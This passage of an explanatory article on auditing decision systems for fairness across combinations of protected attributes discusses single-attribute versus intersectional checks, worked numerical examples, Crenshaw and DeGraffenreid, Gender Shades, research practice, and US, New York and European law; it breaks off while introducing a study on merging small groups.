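# Auditing Fairness Across Several Protected Attributes at Once

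## What a fairness audit compares, and what single-attribute results can hide

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system treats some groups worse than others. The system can be anything that takes in information about people and produces decisions or scores, such as a hiring panel, a bank's credit model or software that labels photographs. The groups are defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability that should not put people at a disadvantage, according to the law or the auditor. Most audits examine one attribute at a time, comparing women with men, then Black people with white people. These are single-attribute groups, each made up of everyone who shares one value of one attribute. A system can pass every single-attribute check and still disadvantage an intersectional group, made up of people who share a combination of values, such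 as Black women over 50.

For each person, the auditor needs the decision and the protected attributes, and ideally the true outcome. True outcomes are often missing. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. The auditor doesn't need to see how the system works. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) models an auditor who sees only protected attributes, outcomes and decisions, and who may not know what else went into the decision, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company bought.

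### The basic measures

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. A system satisfies statistical parity when selection rates are equal across groups. This measure is popular largely because an auditor can compute it without knowing any true outcomes. However, an auditor cannot tell from selection rates alone whether the system is biased or the groups differ in their qualifications.

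An auditor who knows the true outcomes can further divide each group into people who merit the favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay, and people who do not. The true positive rate is the share of the first set who receive the favourable decision, and the false positive rate is the share of the second set who receive it. Equal opportunity means that true positive rates are equal across groups, but Kearns and colleagues use the name for equal *false* positive rates, so two audits that both report "equal opportunity" may have measured different things.

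A system that predicts probabilities is calibrated if, among people given a probability *p* of an outcome, a share *p* turn out to have it. If a lender gives a set of borrowers a 60% chance of repaying, six in ten of them should repay. Scores can be calibrated for borrowers as a whole and still be too low for one group and too high for another.

Whatever the rate, the auditor then looks for a gap, which is the difference between a group's rate and the rate it is compared with, or sometimes the ratio of the two. The best-known threshold for a ratio is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes the rule as declared by anti-discrimination law, which is too strong. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines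 on Employee Selection Procedures, which interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination.

The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can keep using the ratio as a yardstick either way, since it is only a division and a cut-off.

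### A thousand applicants

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and selects 470 people. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| White women | 350 | 168 | 48% |
| Black men | 150 | 72 | 48% |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All men | 550 | 272 | 49.5% |
| All women | 450 | 198 | 44% |
| All white applicants | 750 | 368 | 49.1% |
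| All Black applicants | 250 | 102 | 40.8% |

An auditor comparing selection rates by sex divides 44% by 49.5% and gets 0.89. The same comparison by race gives 0.83. Both ratios are above 0.80, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule for each attribute. But it selects Black women at 0.60 times the rate for white men, which is far below the 0.80 threshold.

Dilution partly explains this. White women make up seven-ninths of the women, so the low rate for Black women has little effect on the rate for all women, which is 7/9 × 48% + 2/9 × 30% = 44%. The employer could select as few as 11 of the 100 Black women and the ratio in the sex check would still be just above 0.80. The race check is more sensitive because Black women are two-fifths of the Black applicants; it would fail once the number selected dropped from 30 to 26. The smaller an intersectional group's share of the wider group, the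 further its selection rate must fall before a single-attribute ratio crosses the threshold.

Cancellation is a separate and worse problem. If the employer in the same table selected 30 fewer Black women and 30 fewer white men, but 30 more white women and 30 more Black men, the single-attribute totals would not change: it would still select 198 women, 272 men, 368 white applicants, and 102 Black applicants. The ratios would still be 0.89 and 0.83, but the employer would select no Black women. If it instead shifted 70 selections in the opposite direction, it would select all 100 Black women. The two ratios are compatible with any selection rate for Black women from zero to 100%.

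Kearns and colleagues give an extreme case, an imaginary population split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier gives the favourable decision to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. Men and women each have a selection rate of 50%, as do Black people and white people, so every single-attribute gap is zero even though Black women and white men are never selected. If each person has a 50% chance of meriting the favourable decision, independent of race and sex, the true and false positive rates also match for each attribute alone, so knowing the true outcomes does not help an auditor who checks one attribute at a time.

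Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result, and stress that it can be intentional or inadvertent. A classifier as extreme as the toy example is unlikely in practice, but they found similar, milder violations when they applied an algorithm for finding disadvantaged groups to real data. Standard machine-learning methods had produced the classifiers with these violations.

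Single-attribute figures can reverse the pattern found within every subgroup. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with admissions to an imaginary university, using numbers adapted from a medical comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Gender A applicants are admitted at a higher rate than gender B applicants within each race (93.1% against 86.7% in race 1, and 73.0% against 68.8% in race 2), but at a lower rate when the races are combined (78.0% against 82.6%). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because three-quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, where admission rates are lower for both genders. An auditor looking at gender alone would conclude that gender A was at a disadvantage. The admission rates would also pass the four-fifths rule on each attribute, with ratios of 0.94 for gender and 0.82 for race,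 although gender B applicants of race 2 are admitted at only 0.74 times the rate of gender A applicants of race 1.

### Why parity carries over in one direction only

If selection rates are equal across the intersectional groups, they are also equal across each single attribute. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for white women and Black women, weighted by each group's share of the women, so it cannot fall outside the range of those two rates. If all four groups in the 1,000-applicant table had a selection rate of 47%, then women, men, Black applicants and white applicants would each have a rate of 47% too.

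The same reasoning covers approximate parity. Foulds and colleagues prove this by tracking the highest and lowest rates. When an auditor merges intersectional groups into larger ones, the highest rate cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. So if the worst ratio between any two intersectional groups is 0.85, no single attribute or smaller set of the attributes can show a ratio below 0.85. The argument also works for true positive rates, with averages over the people who merit the decision, and for calibration, with averages over the people who share a score.

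The rate for a single-attribute group is an average over intersectional groups, and many different sets of rates have the same average, so an auditor who starts with single attributes learns little about the combinations. An auditor who has the data to compare intersectional groups can also derive the single-attribute results from it. However, intersectional groups are smaller, so their rates are noisier.

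### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The idea that discrimination can depend on a combination of attributes is older than this mathematics. Its best-known statement is *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), an article by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term *intersectionality*. She based her argument on a few lawsuits, the first concerning a car plant in St. Louis.

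Five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers in 1975 over a contract that made the last workers hired the first to go in a layoff. The opinion on appeal, the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the numbers. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It did employ other women, in the "cushion room" where workers made seats and upholstery, but no Black women worked there. The company hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 among roughly 8,500 employees, or about 2%, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. Then came a recession. In January 1974 the plant cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and the layoffs reached back to workers hired after May 1968. Every Black woman in production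 lost her job. (Crenshaw's own summary is slightly different: she writes that the company hired no Black women before 1964.)

The trial judge considered the claims one attribute at a time. He found no sex discrimination in the seniority system, partly because General Motors had hired women before Title VII took effect. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The judge thought the race claim belonged with another lawsuit already under way against the company. He would not allow a claim on behalf of Black women as such. He wrote that the plaintiffs should not "combine statutory remedies to create a new 'super-remedy'", and warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

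That ruling lost its authority in its own circuit a year later, when the Eighth Circuit wrote that it did not "subscribe entirely" to the judge's reasoning. In light of two recent Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds, and it reversed part of the rest. Other courts went further. Crenshaw cites *Jefferies*, a 1980 Fifth Circuit decision which held that Title VII does protect Black women. But she argues that even the sympathetic courts seemed to regard such claims as a departure from the standard case.

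The judge's method is essentially that of a single-attribute audit, and Crenshaw's objection to it applies beyond this one company. If a court looks for sex discrimination in what happens to women generally, and for race discrimination in what happens to Black people generally, then white women's experience comes to define sex discrimination and Black men's comes to define race discrimination. The law then protects Black women only so far as their treatment resembles that of white women or Black men. Crenshaw calls this a single-axis framework. As an alternative, she compares discrimination to traffic at a road junction, where an injured person may have been hit from one direction, from another, or from several at once.

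Crenshaw writes that Black women's experience sometimes resembles white women's and sometimes Black men's. Often, she writes, it combines the effects of race and sex discrimination, and sometimes Black women face discrimination as Black women, which is not the sum of the two. The last two cases look different in data. In the 1,000-applicant table, white women and Black men are each selected at a rate 2 points below white men's. Adding those effects predicts a rate of 46% for Black women, but the employer selects 30%. The 16-point difference is an interaction, the part of an intersectional group's result that the separate effects of its attributes do not predict.

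A second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, illustrates a problem auditors still have with small subgroups. The plaintiff, a Black woman, cited figures showing that over the period in dispute white men held 70.3% to 76.8% of first-level supervisory jobs and Black women held between zero and 2.2%. Because she had complained as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent all women and limited her to statistics on Black women. It then noted that two more promotions would have brought Black women up to their expected number, and declined to infer discrimination. Crenshaw criticizes the court for shrinking the sample and then faulting it for being small. She seems right about the unfairness, but a shortfall of two people is weak evidence by itself under any legal doctrine.

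### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of facial analysis software, brought intersectional comparison to a wide audience in computing. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a person in a photograph as male or female. In the two existing test collections they examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects had lighter skin, so they assembled a new benchmark of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for a good balance of men and women and for skin tones at opposite ends of the range.

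Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of appearance. A dermatologist assigned the final labels on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the first three steps as lighter and the last three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark. The error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

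| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| All darker-skinned | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| All lighter-skinned | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

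(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of a label's predictions that are correct. The published figures nevertheless average across groups in the way that plain shares of misclassified faces would.)

Checking sex alone, or skin type alone, would have revealed large gaps in all three products, so this was not a case of fairness gerrymandering. The finer breakdown showed that darker-skinned women accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of all the errors. Face++ is the clearest example. It did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so its 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people does not show a general weakness on darker skin. A company that tried to improve its performance on "darker faces" or on "women" would have been working from a misleading description of the problem.

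The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether picture quality explained the pattern. They looked at the South African faces alone, where resolution was consistent and both skin groups were present. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru leave open whether skin tone itself is the cause, since it may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

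Within about a year of the first audit, Raji and Buolamwini ran newer versions of the three products on the same benchmark (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They report that all three companies had released updates within seven months of the first audit, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The improvement is large, but it is weaker evidence about photographs in general, because the companies knew by then which faces would be in the test and the benchmark was available for download. For comparison, the re-test included products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% on darker-skinned women, and Kairos's had 6.60% overall and 22.50% on darker-skinned women.

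## Why most audits check one attribute at a time

Most companies do not publish their fairness audits, so the best evidence on how often people combine attributes comes from published research. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) searched nine computing conferences for papers on fairness or bias with at least 75 citations, and kept the 26 that proposed a fairness algorithm. Sixteen of the algorithms could work with more than two groups, but only seven of the papers reported results on more than one attribute. The count is dated, and it probably describes a period well before 2022, because a paper usually needs a few years to collect 75 citations.

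In a newer count from medicine, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, Alluhaibi (2026) reviewed 87 records published between January 2019 and August 2026, including some reviews and methods papers, and found intersectional analyses in 22% of them. Alluhaibi alone screened the titles and abstracts and extracted the data, although a second assessor checked the scoring that produced the 22%. The sample favours intersectional work, because Alluhaibi excluded 92 papers at the last stage for reporting no results by group. Including them would lower the share to about 11%.

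A larger review by Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, covers 467 studies from searches up to September 2024. Of these, 55.9% examined race or ethnicity, 51.6% sex or gender, and 30.2% age. These shares add up to 138%, so at least 88 studies must have examined two or more of the three attributes. Yet Liu and colleagues report that few studies considered how attributes intersect. Researchers with data on several attributes often check them one at a time.

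### Attributes that researchers had and did not use

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) took the closest look at the habit of checking one attribute at a time, in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. They reviewed 142 papers published up to 2021, which used 36 datasets between them. Counting each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, they recorded 280 experiments. For 233 of these, they could work out or reasonably guess which attributes the researchers had treated as protected.

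Three of the datasets recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used that information. Measures of socioeconomic status were more common, but researchers often left them out or treated them as ordinary inputs to a prediction. None of the datasets recorded religion, belief or political opinion. Race dominated. *Unveiling the blindspots* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024), a short version of the study, reports that 17 datasets included race and that researchers used it 167 times.

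Even for race, researchers usually dropped or merged groups. COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool used in US courts, and the news organization ProPublica compiled a dataset of its scores for people in Broward County, Florida, with six racial categories. Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that used the dataset, 59 of which gave enough information to reconstruct how the researchers had handled race. Researchers dropped the smaller groups in 38 papers, merged groups in 20, and kept all six in one. Fifty-three of the 59 papers used only two groups, most often African-American and Caucasian. Only the paper that kept all six categories had separate groups for Asian or Native American people.

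The corpus ends in 2021, so Simson and colleagues also checked a set of papers from 2023. They found largely the same practices, except that researchers had quickly adopted Folktables, a newer family of datasets built from US Census data.

### Methods built for two groups

A technical explanation is that many fairness algorithms accept only one attribute with two values, so software that offers them has to fit the data to that format. Wang and colleagues give the example of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit from IBM, which codes race as White and Non-White. Two-value coding is also common in research. *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (Chien, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examined 139 papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness between 2018 and 2022. Researchers mostly coded gender as female or male and race as Black or White, or as African-American or not, and they tended to split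 age in two at 25 or 65. They did not define the labels in 89.7% of the papers.

The limits of the algorithms explain less than they seem to. Of the 26 papers Wang and colleagues counted, nine had an algorithm that could handle more than two groups but reported no results on a second attribute. Anyone with such an algorithm can recode race and sex as a single attribute with four values (Black women, Black men, white women, white men) and run it unchanged, as Wang and colleagues did with two general-purpose methods. Auditors have even less reason to check only one attribute, since measuring a gap takes only counting and division. The algorithms' limits matter more to someone trying to repair a system.

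Simson and colleagues suspect that convenience is part of the reason. Using only two groups makes it easier to present a new method and compare it with older ones, and each paper that does so makes the practice more normal for later papers. They call this speculation, and the pattern they document would look the same if researchers were simply copying one another.

The choice of coding can change the results. Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used records of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls, and found seven different combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and cut-off. They then trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The average correlation between combinations was 0.75 for the performance rankings but 0.04 for the fairness rankings, so a model's fairness ranking under one combination was almost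 no help in predicting its ranking under another.

### Standard datasets and missing records

Fairness researchers keep reusing a few familiar datasets, above all COMPAS, the Adult income data and German Credit. An attribute missing from those is likely to be missing from the literature. Researchers sometimes misread even these datasets. Ten of the 22 papers that used German Credit reported taking people's sex from a column that doesn't contain the information needed to determine it. The reliance on familiar datasets extends to medicine, where Liu and colleagues found that 66% of studies analysed only public datasets.

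The datasets reflect a shortage of records. Privacy law restricts the use of health and religious data in Europe, and US law limits what employers may ask about disability. European data seldom include race. Missing records are therefore a good explanation for why religion and disability almost never appear, but they don't explain why researchers who have both race and sex for every person in a file fail to combine them.

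The US may soon lose one of the few official data sources that already break workers down by two protected attributes at once. Larger private employers file an annual form, the EEO-1, which counts their workers by job category, race and sex, with separate figures for men and women within each racial group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted in July 2026 to drop the form, with public comments open until 24 August, according to *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion piece against the change. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that employers might still need to collect the data under some state laws and the Uniform Guidelines.

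### Groups too small or too many

Noisy results for small groups are another possible reason. Simson and colleagues note that the groups researchers drop are always the smaller ones, and take this as a sign that researchers worry about statistical reliability, often without saying so. If so, researchers still often don't report how uncertain their group results are. In the diagnostic-AI review, 83% of the records gave the size of each group, but only 44% gave any measure of uncertainty for the group results.

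The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of attributes. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 17 protected grounds, and Wolters calculates in *Beyond Silos* that there are 131,036 combinations of 2 to 15 of them. He concedes that more than three or four are unlikely to matter in one situation. Even so, there are 3,196 combinations of two, three or four grounds, without counting the different values each ground can take.

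Small subgroups are a good reason to leave some combinations of attributes untested, but not to skip them all. The version of COMPAS that researchers usually use covers about 7,000 people, including several hundred Black women. That is plenty for a useful comparison by race and sex together, the combination that most of the data would support.

### Comparisons under US employment law

The practice also has legal roots. Title VII prohibits discrimination on a list of grounds. The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* considered each ground separately, and courts have since read the list in different ways. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a selection procedure that disproportionately excludes a group, even if nobody intended it to.

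Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer compares the selection rates of men and women, and then compares each racial or ethnic group with whichever has the highest rate. In a set of questions and answers published in 1979, the federal agencies responsible for the Guidelines said employers had no obligation to compare white men, white women, Black men and Black women with one another. They reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination. Their reasoning may hold for many hiring tests, but a procedure can pass both single-attribute checks and still have an adverse impact on a subgroup, as in the example of the employer with 1,000 applicants.

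Even the single-attribute comparisons have lost federal support. Executive Order 14281 set out "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its June 2026 opinion against the Guidelines at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says that private plaintiffs can still sue and that the Guidelines remained in the federal code after the opinion.

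Some states are resisting. On 17 September 2026, 14 state attorneys general declared disparate-impact liability valid under both state and federal law (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). California has gone furthest on combinations of attributes. Its civil rights statutes have expressly covered discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics since January 2025, and its regulators also say that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring systems (PYMNTS, 2026, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*). A Black woman in California can therefore challenge a hiring algorithm for how it treats Black women. The state's employment rules treat bias testing as relevant evidence in such a case but do not specify which groups to compare.

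Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" on a list of grounds and to review their high-risk systems every year, but it did not require them to compare groups defined by combinations of those grounds. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. Auditors should check for later amendments before relying on the original text.

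### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City is the main exception to single-attribute auditing. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results.

The rules New York City adopted in 2023 require auditors to calculate an impact ratio for every category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined. A category's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate. If a tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

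The rules include a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. These are some of its rows.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| All Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
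| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

No ratio for sex or race alone falls below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Of the 14 intersectional categories, only Native American women have a ratio below it, at 0.79. That group has 17 women, and if the employer had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

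The auditor may also leave that ratio out, because the rules allow the exclusion of any category with less than 2% of the data. In this example, that covers the last three rows of the table. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the exclusion as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines, but the Guidelines apply their 2% threshold to whole racial groups. The same threshold removes more people when it is applied to combinations of attributes. The damage is limited because the auditor must justify each exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate, from which any reader can work out the ratio.

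A minimum number of people would have guarded against unreliable ratios better than a minimum percentage. The second example in the rules has only 168 people with known sex and race, who receive scores for "culture fit". Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, who make up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor must calculate a ratio for that category. In the larger sample, the auditor could drop the same category even though it had 32 women and its ratio would be more reliable.

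This second example also shows that crossing two attributes can reveal a larger disparity than checking each one separately. The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women, because only 3 of the 12 score above the median.

The duty covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so an auditor need not look at age or disability. The city sets no pass mark. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, says in its guidance that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

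### Compliance and enforcement in New York

Few employers appeared to comply in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. These numbers are hard to interpret because an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its software.

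Employers have considerable room to conclude that the law does not cover their tools. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city defined this phrase narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions people reached on other grounds. Each company in effect decides for itself whether its tool qualifies.

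The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement, covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Among the same 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations and the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

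Enforcement seems to have picked up since. Mills reports that the city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has issued its first fines, but does not name any company that paid one. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the city asks about them.

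Local Law 144 is therefore only weak evidence that a legal duty changes practice. The published audits cross race with sex, as the law requires, but most of the employers in the student survey published nothing. Legal duties also do not explain the research literature well. Title VII does not bind a computer scientist testing an algorithm on public data or a hospital researcher studying chest X-rays, yet both tend to check one attribute at a time.

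### European and British law

EU law generally treats each ground of discrimination separately, as Wolters describes. The EU's Court of Justice stated this most clearly in 2016, in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin*. A pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognize same-sex partnerships until 2011, when David Parris was 64, so no gay member of his age could have met the condition in time. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that the two grounds together could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone. The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* had reasoned in much the same way.

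The European Parliament called for a different approach in a resolution of July 2022, and the Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 partly adopts one. It defines discrimination to include discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as race or disability. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. But the directive specifies that this definition does not oblige employers to collect data on any ground other than sex, and larger employers must report only the pay gaps between women and men. A worker can therefore bring an intersectional claim under the directive, although no employer has to produce the figures that would support it.

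Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would let people claim direct discrimination because of a combination of two protected characteristics, but no government has brought it into force. Even if one did, the section would not cover three characteristics together, or a neutral rule that disadvantages a combined group, which is the kind of harm that an audit of selection rates usually detects.

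### The case for single attributes

Auditors have good reasons to begin with single attributes, and sometimes to stop there. Single-attribute groups are larger. In New York's worked example, each sex has more than a thousand people and the smallest racial group has 41, while the smallest intersectional group has 17. Checking one attribute at a time also requires fewer comparisons, so fewer are likely to show a misleading difference by chance. An auditor who compares every category with the highest one makes 7 comparisons for sex and race taken separately, and 13 for the two combined.

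Single-attribute results also have a clearer legal meaning. A gap between women and men is relevant to a claim in every legal system described here. A gap for Black women may support a claim in California, but a claim based on it may fail before the Court of Justice if the gaps for race and sex alone are too small. An employer assessing where it is most exposed to lawsuits can therefore reasonably check single attributes first. Checking one attribute also carries less privacy risk, because each attribute an auditor adds to a file makes people easier to identify. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but still recommend intersectional work.

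Single-attribute findings can also be large and easy to act on. PYMNTS describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. Auditors can find a problem of that size by checking race alone, although a finer breakdown might help them locate its cause.

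These advantages shrink as the data grow, so they are strongest for an employer with 168 applicants and weak for a platform with four million. They also affect which results an auditor should rely on much more than which ones to calculate. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for people who build models. They say it can make sense to train an algorithm on fewer, broader groups, but recommend evaluating it on as many groups as the data identify. An auditor who already has the race and sex of every applicant can produce the combined table in minutes and still give the single-attribute results more weight where the combined groups are tiny.

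## Choosing the attributes and groups, and getting the data

An auditor who knows everyone's race and sex, each recorded as one of two values, has four intersectional groups to compare. Each additional two-valued attribute doubles that number, so *n* two-valued attributes give 2ⁿ full combinations. Attributes with more values increase the total faster.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example for Europe. They take three attributes with two values each (whether a person is white, is cisgender and has a same-sex orientation), then gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

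2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

Some of these groups would be empty, because a person's ethnic background largely determines whether they are white. But the list leaves out age, and adding five age bands would raise the count to 12,960. Even with 2,592 groups, an audit of 10,000 people would average about four people per group.

The count covers only groups that specify every attribute, so it leaves out groups such as all women over 50, which specifies only sex and age. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, include these partial combinations by giving each attribute one extra value, "unspecified". A two-valued attribute then has three options, so *n* such attributes give 3ⁿ groups. The European example then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13 = 14,040 groups, including the whole population.

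| Two-valued attributes | Full combinations | Including partial combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

Partial combinations are worth checking because they contain more people than full combinations. If a system treats women over 50 slightly worse whatever their race, each racial group may have too few women over 50 to reveal it, while all of them together may be enough. Checking the partial combinations takes little computation, because Filippi and colleagues go through the data only once, counting people and favourable decisions in each full combination, and then add up those counts to get the counts for every larger group.

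### Which groups to compare

The simplest approach is to compare every combination of attributes that the data allow, so the auditor doesn't have to guess who is at a disadvantage. However, this approach misses any attribute that nobody recorded and any group hidden inside a broad category. It also produces many tiny groups, some of which will show large gaps by chance. Automated search can check a long list of groups, but the tiny ones will still have too few people for reliable comparisons.

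Auditors can instead start from documented harm. Crenshaw chose race and sex because of what had happened to Black women in court. Himmelreich and colleagues mention discrimination in Europe against Hungarian Roma in housing and against French people of Maghrebi origin in employment. A short list like this makes each result easier to interpret, since there was already a reason to expect it. But researchers can only document harm to groups they have thought to study, and a new technology may cause harm in a new way. For example, software that scores people on how they play online games might disadvantage older people with a hand tremor, a group that no study of interviews or CVs would have identified.

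A minimum group size removes rates that are mostly noise. The auditor can derive the minimum from a statistical test or set a simple cut-off, such as the 2% share in New York's Local Law 144. But the people it excludes may be those who most need an audit. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the standard of fairness should not be lower for groups that have historically faced discrimination, and they point out that such groups are often under-represented in data. A group that is large in the population can therefore fall below the minimum. If an employer's advertising reaches few Black women, for example, a cut-off may excuse the employer from checking how it treats those who apply. Himmelreich and colleagues also want measures that do not discourage data collection. A cut-off can discourage it, because an organization with fewer records of a group is less likely to have to report on that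 group.

Affected people can name groups that others might overlook. Job applicants might mention an accent, a headscarf or years spent caring for children, none of which is usually recorded. But people may not know that a system has treated their group badly, because a rejected applicant can't compare their result with anyone else's. Consultation also favours groups that have organizations to speak for them.

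A sensible auditor would combine these approaches. The auditor can use documented harm and consultation to fix a short list of groups before anyone looks at the results, then calculate rates for the remaining combinations and treat any large gaps as leads to follow up. For groups below the minimum size, the auditor can still publish the number of people and the number selected, without drawing a conclusion.

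### Merging small groups

Auditors may be tempted to merge small groups. To test the effects of merging, Wang and colleagues used the category "Asian Pacific Islander", which activists in the United States created in the late 1960s to unite people of very different origins. They trained a standard neural network and five fairness algorithms on 2018 census data for California. One task was to predict a person's income, and the other was to predict whether their commute took more than 20 minutes.

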